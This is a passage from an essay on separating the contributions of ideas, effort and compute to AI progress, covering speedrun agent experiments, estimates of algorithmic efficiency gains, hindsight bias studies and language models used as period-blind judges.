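The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9, the agent scored 50%. The experiment used four models and five ways of organizing the search, with three repeats of each combination. There were 6,840 runs in total, each lasting up to 20 hours.

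Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hint formats. Telling this agent the idea at least doubled what it achieved on the same budget, so the gain can't have come from more attempts. But even with a description of what to do, the agent missed more than half of the improvement, because it lacked both the ideas for the changes and the skill to carry them out.

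DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it attempted the complicated changes in the hint and produced faulty programs, whereas without a hint it often left the original program unchanged. Knowing an idea can therefore make a team's results worse, at least for a while, if the team can't implement it.

The format of the hint mattered almost as much as whether there was one. When the same change was described in three formats, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43% of the improvement with pseudocode, depending on how it searched, 16 to 26% with ordinary prose, and 12 to 25% with the imitation paper. Pseudocode includes part of the work of turning an idea into a program, so some of its benefit was saved effort. Adding the other formats to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in nine comparisons out of ten. The 46% came from the one exception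 and may have been partly luck, so 40% is the safer figure.

Some of the winning programs may also have been in the models' training data. If so, the agents without hints already had access to a few of the answers, and the experiment understates how much hints help. The researchers acknowledged this possibility, although the low scores suggest that the models had memorized little.

### What newer agents can do

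By March 2026, competitors had reduced the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. METR (2026) classified all 77 records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the competition made it 1.6 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the techniques taken directly account for 55% of the speedup and the invented ideas for 14%. Much of the competition was therefore a search for known ideas that worked in a new setting. METR noted that the public history includes only successful attempts, so the cost of this search is unknown.

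Four of the records credited both an AI agent and a person. *Aster* (2026) reports that one system cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of changes to low-level code. METR judged that none of the four records contained a deep idea, but it also found them similar to recent human records. Four records are also too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

Longer tests in which agents weren't given the answer remained difficult. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a benchmark that measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover on a fixed compute budget. Claude Opus 4.6, the better of two models tested, recovered 9.3%. Making up five months of progress is much harder than matching one record, so this score doesn't mean that agents had become worse since 2025.

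Agents with access to other people's ideas have done far better. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked for about two weeks on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change only the training method and its settings, and they could read human competitors' submissions. They made about 10,000 training runs, and their best result needed 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. In a separate phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many, but none improved on the starting point.

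This contrast is sharper than the one from 2025. The agents could now carry out, combine and tune known ideas well enough to beat people, so new ideas had become the scarcer input. But the comparison was informal. The novelty rule excluded anything already published, which human competitors were free to use, and the agents had weaknesses that could have made good ideas fail. For example, they sometimes gave up on a new method too early because they had tested it without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. The software around the agents may have mattered less. *Prime Agent* (2026), which reports later runs lasting several days, found that the choice of software affected the final records much less than random variation did. Stronger models have appeared since, and they might do better under the novelty rule.

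Prime Intellect's record is also a real example of the search-cost objection. The agents used 10,000 runs and mostly combined and tuned ideas that other people had published. Even a hundred runs of the winning recipe, to make sure that it worked, would be only about 1% of that total, so someone relying on the replication cost ratio would wrongly credit 99% of the work to a brilliant idea.

### Why old results become cheaper to repeat

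AI agents can now attempt to replicate whole papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, published between 1990 and 2026. The agent receives a paper with one figure of results hidden, then has 60 minutes and one-seventh of a chip to run experiments and produce the figure. The task is difficult partly because the agent has to work out many details that the original researchers settled but left out of the paper.

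The group trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its programmer. An automated judge preferred Faraday's work to that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. With Faraday directing it, GPT-5.5 did 8% better on average. This suggests that GPT-5.5 had lacked judgment about how to fill in the missing details more than it had lacked programming skill. The judgment resembles Collins's tacit knowledge, except that a model apparently learned some of it by practicing on papers, without contact with a laboratory.

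An hour on part of a chip costs very little, but many of the original experiments were too large to repeat in that time, so the agent produces a smaller version. Dividing the cost of the small version by the cost of the full experiment would make the ratio much too low.

The ratio for a complete repeat also falls over the years. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model that the speedrun imitates, in 2019. METR cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach that the cost of training it has since fallen about 75-fold. If a repeat in 2019 would have cost as much as the original, the ratio has dropped from 100% to about 1.3%. The faster training methods that other people found later do not make the OpenAI researchers' 2019 idea any better.

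Cheaper compute and better coding agents can reverse how an advance is classified. Suppose a result first cost $500,000 in compute and $500,000 in labor, and a rival could have repeated it the same year for $400,000 of each. The repeat would have cost 80% as much as the original, so the advance looks like a product of effort. Five years later, the compute costs a tenth as much, and coding agents have cut the labor cost to a fifth. A repeat now costs $120,000, or 12% of the original cost, so the same advance looks like a product of insight.

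Released code has an even larger effect, because anyone can run the program without understanding the idea. The ratio is then close to zero, whether the original work was inspired or routine. A useful estimate therefore has to use the prices and tools from when the first team did the work, and the people repeating it should know the idea but not have the code. Using the tools of the time is especially important for alignment results from the early 2020s, because researchers can now repeat them with much better coding agents than the original teams had.

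## Can experiments separate the gains from better algorithms and from more computing power?

The cost of repeating a result reflects both the value of its idea and the price of compute. Machine learning researchers can avoid this problem by comparing an old method and a new one using the same amount of compute. But researchers produced the best-known figure for language models by analyzing records of past models with a method borrowed from economics.

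### Crediting whatever is left over

Growth accounting measures how much a country's output, labor and capital have grown, then attributes any output growth that the inputs don't explain to better methods. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labor by 1%. If capital earns a third of national income and labor two-thirds, the growth of these inputs explains 1.67 percentage points. The other 1.33 points are the Solow residual, named after the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 credited seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour since 1909 to technical change. But the residual also includes the effects of anything unmeasured, such as better-educated workers, and any errors in the data.

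Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as a residual. Suppose a new model used 20 times as much compute as an old one, but the old method would have needed 100 times as much to match the new model's performance. Researchers would usually credit the remaining factor of 5 to algorithms.

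Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this reasoning to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known formula,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and text, and that this effect grows at a steady rate every year. Fitting the formula to the data then gave the rate.

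The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for 42% of the combined gain and compute for 58%. A Shapley calculation using predicted performance attributed between 5 and 40% of the gain to algorithms.

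Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. The halving time was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving times in that range imply gains between about 190-fold (at 14.3 months) and about 17 million-fold (at 4.5 months).

Laboratories also choose how much compute and data to use, which can bias the estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled. If more skilled laboratories also use more data, the analysis attributes some of the effect of their skill to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If their skill lets them use less data, the analysis overestimates it. In his simulations, true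 progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress, because their data gave an exponent β of about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. They attributed the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. If the difference is due to an error, their rate could be about nine times too high, and dividing the whole rate by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to 3-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. He would prefer to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

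### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold figure.

They expressed each result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one does equally well with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). This lets the gain vary with the amount of compute, whereas most earlier estimates assumed a single number.

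Gundlach and colleagues ran the ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a small version of the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time, adjusted the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range | Applied before each layer's main step instead of after | 1.87 |
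| Optimizer, the rule for updating parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a calculation inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. A larger gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while the transformer compares the words in a passage directly. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separately measured gains.

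Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model are suited to each other. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so removing one part from a finished design can exaggerate what that part contributed. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made to transformers since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together lost only a factor of 1.33. These combined figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give gains of 2.7-fold for the four changes and 5.9-fold for the whole move from the LSTM, both still below the predictions.

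Some innovations were too hard to test in small models. For these, published estimates suggest gains of about 3-fold from better data, 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into pieces, and 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Including these gains raises the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Two gains that grow with compute

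To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For both designs, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's compute advantage. A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes help by about the same modest factor at any size.

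The other gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake about how to spend compute. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of the increase on size, so that with ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula to calculate the benefit of the change, without running new experiments. They assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's rule and then switched to Hoffmann's, although for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers used.

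At the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain and that rebalancing size and data gave 3.7-fold. Together these come to

352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300.

All the innovations they counted gave 3,360-fold, so the share of the two changes on a logarithmic scale is

log 1,300 / log 3,360 ≈ 88%.

The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, and a gap of 6.5-fold remains between 3,360 and 22,000.

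These totals rest on a very long extrapolation. The 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 100,000 times the compute used in the largest LSTM experiments. The experiments show how both designs perform with little compute, and real models show how transformers perform with a lot. The figure of 352 depends most on how an LSTM would perform with the 2023 budget, which has been calculated but not tested.

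Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding performance at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two algorithmic changes still made up most of the gain, so the conclusion that they mattered most is much safer than the 88% figure. That conclusion could still be wrong if LSTMs scale better than these experiments suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

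### Why the answer depends on scale and baseline

A gain that grows with compute makes it hard to say when progress happened. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose laboratories switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, Ho and colleagues' method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms since 2018, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

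Crediting all of that tenfold growth to compute would be just as misleading, because the same compute would have achieved much less with an LSTM. The transformer and compute are complements, and how important the transformer looks depends on the scale of the measurement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations. Chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in a decade, so a researcher who trains small models could reasonably say that hardware mattered more. A laboratory with a 2023 budget gained 3,360-fold from the same innovations and would say that algorithms mattered more.

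The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold. The second comparison may understate progress. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), later studies found that the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, with one estimating a 7-fold benefit at 10²² operations and another 20-fold at 10²⁰.

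Like the choice of baseline, the choice of performance target can change how much of a gain is credited to algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition had halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy had halved every 0.67 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models might need an unlimited amount of compute to match the best recent ones. If the target is hard enough, almost all of the gain is therefore credited to algorithms.

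For a funder or a government, a comparison with fixed compute is often the useful one. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, made such a comparison using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which the total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. It estimated that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold and the halving time about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the gain would still have come from the transformer.

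### Better models or better data

The residual also includes gains from better training data. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not separate these from gains from better use of the same data. Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argued that calling the whole residual "algorithmic progress" is misleading for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data either, because loss depends on which text a model has to predict.

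In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every design on every collection. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

They concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a design effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The gains look less independent when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold predicts a combined gain of 44-fold, but switching from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, multiplying the separate gains greatly overstates the combined gain.

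The advantage of data may also shrink in larger models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Patel and Han add that much work on model design made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Experiments with small models measure almost none of that benefit.

Even a precise figure for the gain from better data would not separate ideas from effort. Training a classifier to pick out useful web pages is an idea, while paying thousands of experts to write examples is mostly effort, but both improve the data and so would raise the 12-fold figure.

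### Rival estimates

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, reviewed the criticisms. He called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that data and a few scale-dependent changes probably explain much of the residual. He was also suspicious of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Yet he raised his own best guess for the yearly gain to 10-fold. That figure includes gains from better data and from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

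Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made another estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combining 38 tests into a single scale of capability.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Designs and data in small models, scored on easy questions |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Listed innovations, extrapolated to large models, scored by loss |
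| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | Residual for 231 models, scored by loss |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6-fold | Residual on a combined scale of 38 tests |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold, probably between 2 and 50 | Ho's judgment for all training |

Over ten years, the lowest rate compounds to about 90-fold and the highest to ten billion-fold. Part of the difference is real, because the estimates cover different stages of training and different kinds of performance. But Ho doubts his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different.

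### Would slower growth in compute have led to other ideas?

Cunningham and colleagues agree with Gundlach's group that a single multiplier for algorithms is wrong. They give an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and compute, multiplied by compute. If quality is 100 and compute is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising compute to 100 increases capability to 10,000, but raising quality to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also rises above 100.

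They then offer another explanation of the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for algorithms that would benefit. If compute had stayed fixed, they would have had reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic groups do now. The 155-fold gain at fixed compute would then underestimate what researchers could find under a lasting limit on compute, because hardly anyone was looking for it.

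The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support, since its competitors made training much faster on a fixed set of chips. But many of their techniques came from papers written while the rest of the field was scaling up, so the competition can't show how well researchers would have done if everyone had been limited to small computers.

Compute also helps people find ideas. If an algorithm does only slightly better in a small test, the gain may look like noise, or the algorithm may even look like a failure, and people can learn its real value only from a larger experiment. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because he had tested small models. The better rule was a new idea because it told developers what to do differently, but discovering it took a series of expensive training runs.

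### What alignment research lacks

These experiments depend on one agreed measure, many comparable systems and parts that researchers can remove. Researchers have recorded loss, a single number, for years, yet measuring performance with test questions instead changed the apparent importance of data. Alignment has no equivalent of loss. A model can become more honest while getting worse at refusing dangerous requests, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two. Even with 231 models and a common measure, Ho and colleagues' estimate of the halving time was uncertain by a factor of three, and alignment researchers have far fewer systems with comparable results.

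Researchers can easily remove some alignment methods, for example by skipping the stage that trains a model on people's preferences, and compare the results. They can't do the same with a concept, such as the idea that a model might behave well only during tests, because the concept has already influenced which methods researchers developed and how they check them.

Alignment methods may have no compute-equivalent gain, even when an experiment can remove them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists training on human preferences and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, among the changes that efficiency measures don't really capture. These methods are mainly meant to change how a model behaves, and more compute for the old method might never produce the same behavior. The gain would then be infinite or undefined, and the method would get all the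 credit whether it came from a rare insight or a year of routine testing.

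## How does knowing the outcome distort these judgments?

No experiment can remove a concept from the history of alignment, so someone has to judge how much it mattered. The people best qualified to judge already know which ideas worked, as do the historians and survey respondents who judge advances in other fields. They can all be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened.

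### What the experiments found

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) describes the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of obscure events, such as the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. Some students estimated the probability of every outcome without knowing what had happened. Others first read that a particular outcome had occurred. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of the reported outcomes were false.

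In one version, students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Knowing the ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and knowing it themselves raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A historian trying to work out how promising a line of research looked at the time has much the same task.

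Some of the rise in the first experiment could be reasonable, because a Gurkha victory is evidence that the Gurkhas were strong. That reasoning doesn't apply to the other two experiments, in which the students were trying to reconstruct an opinion formed without that evidence.

The ending students read also changed which facts they thought were important. One description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average if they had read that the British won, 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 if they had read no ending. So people who know the result may pick out different causes, which is a more serious problem for attribution than overestimating how likely the result was.

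In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff ran similar experiments with scientific results. In one example, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether it starts to behave like a mother. According to Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, everyone read how the experiments worked, but only some people read the results. Those who knew the results found them less surprising than the others expected to find them, and thought them more likely to hold up if someone repeated the experiment.

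Replications have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated both studies closely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, gives their effect for the 1975 experiment as 0.60 standard deviations, with 890 participants. It also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. For the study of scientific results, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only Chen's replication, which found an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants.

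The existence of hindsight bias isn't in much doubt. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on it, covering medicine, law, business and politics. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. An early meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. The effect varies so much with the event and the question that nobody can correct a historian's estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

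### Two errors in opposite directions

A known idea tends to look obvious. Fischhoff calculated that reading about an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. Suppose a rival had a 5% chance per year of thinking of some idea, for an expected wait of 20 years. A judge who doubled the odds would put the yearly chance at about 9.5% and the wait at about 10.5 years. The judge would then think the field was closer to finding the idea through ordinary work than it was, and would give effort too much of the credit.

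A good story has the opposite effect and gives ideas too much of the credit. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias, and that people who look back tend to settle on one cause and stop searching. The first cause they think of is often something a person did on purpose. A scientist's moment of insight fits this pattern well, while three years of failed runs, borrowed equipment and routine measurement do not, so people reduce the story of the advance to the insight.

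A person can make both mistakes about the same advance, for example by saying that anybody could have thought of a hot-air balloon and also that the Montgolfier brothers' idea was what got people into the air. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel, because the first affects judgments of how hard the idea was to find and the second affects judgments of what caused the advance.

### Failures that histories leave out

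A history that contains only successes would mislead even a judge with no hindsight bias. Suppose researchers try 200 new ideas and 20 expansions of known methods, and ten of each succeed. One new idea in twenty worked, compared with half of the expansions, but the history will describe ten advances of each kind, so the two may look like equally good bets. If an expansion costs ten times as much as a trial of a new idea, the two are equally good value, but the history doesn't contain the numbers needed to work that out.

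Histories also omit discoveries that people could have made and didn't. Sen Chai's draft paper *Moving Beyond Bibliometrics* (2013) studies one of these, RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA switches off a particular gene. Around 1990, plant biologists gave petunias extra genetic material for making pigment, expecting darker flowers, but got paler ones, some completely white. Researchers reported similar oddities in fungi in 1992, in worms in 1995 and in virus-resistant plants in 1997. Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues identified double-stranded RNA as the trigger in 1998, and Fire and Mello won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006.

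Chai interviewed scientists who had been in a position to make the discovery. Many had treated the effect as a tool for switching off genes, not as something to explain. People who worked on plants, fungi and worms didn't connect each other's observations, and some hesitated to propose anything that contradicted accepted theory. For about eight years, the field had the puzzling results but no explanation, and more experiments of the same kind would mostly have repeated those results. A history that began with the 1998 paper would miss this delay. But the people Chai interviewed knew about the Nobel Prize, so hindsight bias may also have distorted their memories of what they had overlooked.

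Chai also tested whether existing theories of creativity could have predicted who would make the discovery. These theories come mostly from studies of successful scientists, and they link creativity to traits such as youth, prestige and a position between separate groups of colleagues. In data from before 1998 on some 3,900 researchers, all the traits together explained 0.6% of the variance in who wrote the prize-winning paper.

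That result is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because the paper had only six authors and explained variance is a harsh measure for such a rare event. If all six had a trait found in only a tenth of the field, it would have narrowed the search tenfold but explained only 1.4% of the variance. The traits actually used also explained only 13% of the variance in how often other people cited the researchers' 1998 papers. This is better evidence that the traits are weak predictors, because citations are much easier to predict.

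Any count of missed discoveries is too low because it leaves out those the field is still overlooking. Chai could identify this one because somebody eventually made it.

### Arguing for the other outcome

Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians judged a case after learning the correct diagnosis. Those who first gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, though still some. Slovic and Fischhoff got a similar result with scientific findings.

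Munnich and colleagues asked all their participants to explain an alternative result, whether or not they knew the real one, and found little hindsight bias. They suggest that the explanations may have removed it. Their study can't confirm this, because it had no group that skipped the explanations. The groups were also small, with about 37 people each in one experiment and 55 in the other, so a single comparison would miss an effect as large as Chen's about half the time.

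The details of the instruction matter. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was bound to happen. They also found that some counterfactual thinking makes the bias worse. Imagining that an athlete would have won if she had trained harder gives people a satisfying explanation for her defeat, which makes the defeat seem more inevitable. The standard question about research, whether an advance would have come without a certain idea, has the same form, so just thinking about it may make a judge more convinced that the idea was decisive. It would be safer to ask for two ways the idea could have failed and two ways the field could have reached the same result without it.

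### Forecasts and blind judges

A forecast recorded before the result is known can't contain hindsight. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope collected such forecasts for *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), in which 208 academic experts predicted how different incentives would change people's effort on a simple keyboard task. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly all of the individual ones, and more frequently cited experts did no better than the rest.

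Machine learning results seem to be hard to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people which of two research ideas would score higher on standard tests. Experts on language processing were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained for the task was right 64% of the time. In neuroscience, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reported that experts could tell a real summary of a study from one with altered results 63% of the time, and models 81%. Both expert figures are reason to doubt claims that a method was obviously going to work.

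Such forecasts provide only part of the evidence needed to attribute an advance. Forecasters read the idea in the question, so a poor forecast shows that the idea had to be tested, but not that it was hard to think of. To measure that difficulty, someone would have to ask researchers what they planned to try, seal their answers, and check a few years later whether the successful idea was among them. Hardly any field has such records, and they cannot be created for advances already made.

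Bradon, in *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, found that information about the outcome influenced people's opinion of an experiment's design more than any other factor did. To blind judges of past work to outcomes, an organizer could collect research proposals from a single year, including many that led nowhere, remove all later information, and ask the judges to rate how original and how promising each one was. Including the failures would also address the bias that comes from looking only at successes.

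Blinding fails if the judges recognize the proposals, and specialists will recognize the famous ones. People from another field might not, but they are less able to say what a competent researcher would have found obvious. Language models look like attractive judges because their knowledge covers many fields and an experimenter can control what they are trained on.

### Language models as judges

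Ordinary language models are also trained on the histories. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a small open model, with 20 billion parameters, could recognize a reinterpretation. A reinterpretation is a change in how scientists describe the world, such as Einstein's decision to do without the aether. The model chose between two candidate explanations in each of five episodes, three historical and two constructed for the test.

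| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so on average the model could do the task only when it saw the real names. Relativity was the exception, apparently because its formula is recognizable even when its symbols are renamed. The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging.

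Recall is probably not the whole explanation. Replacing every name with an arbitrary one reduced accuracy on the constructed episodes from 83% to 25%, even though they had no famous ending to remember. The replacement must have removed some useful meaning or confused the model. There were also only five episodes, each repeated twelve times, and much stronger models exist. A stronger model might reason better about a disguised case, but it would also be better at identifying the original.

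Another approach is to instruct the model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about later facts and 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% of questions that did not ask about a later event but whose answer had been influenced by one. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that moved them to 2021 had not yet happened.

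Questions about the history of research are mostly of this indirect kind. Asking how promising neural networks looked in 2005 doesn't mention later events, but knowing about them affects the answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions, with success rates of about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. But the test counted a success whenever the model switched to the older of two answers, and a model can do that by working out which answer the experimenter wants, even though the newer answer is still available to it.

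### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913.

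Later information still gets into models trained on old text. Libraries add stamps and catalog notes to old books, and a catalog may list a journal under the year of its first issue. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a volume of a series that had begun before 1913. They also cite a report that Talkie could name the US president of 1936. Further training to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge if a modern model writes or grades the answers. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by allowing only answers built almost entirely from words in the old source texts.

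Two tests for leaks of later knowledge into the models used a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first measured how much probability each model gave to the words in a description of an event. For models trained on old text, this probability began to fall around the cutoff date and stayed lower afterward, while for an ordinary modern model it stayed roughly flat. In the second, the models had to explain an event and give its year. Of TypewriterLM's two question-answering versions, the one that scored better when the year counted correctly explained 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it when the year was ignored.

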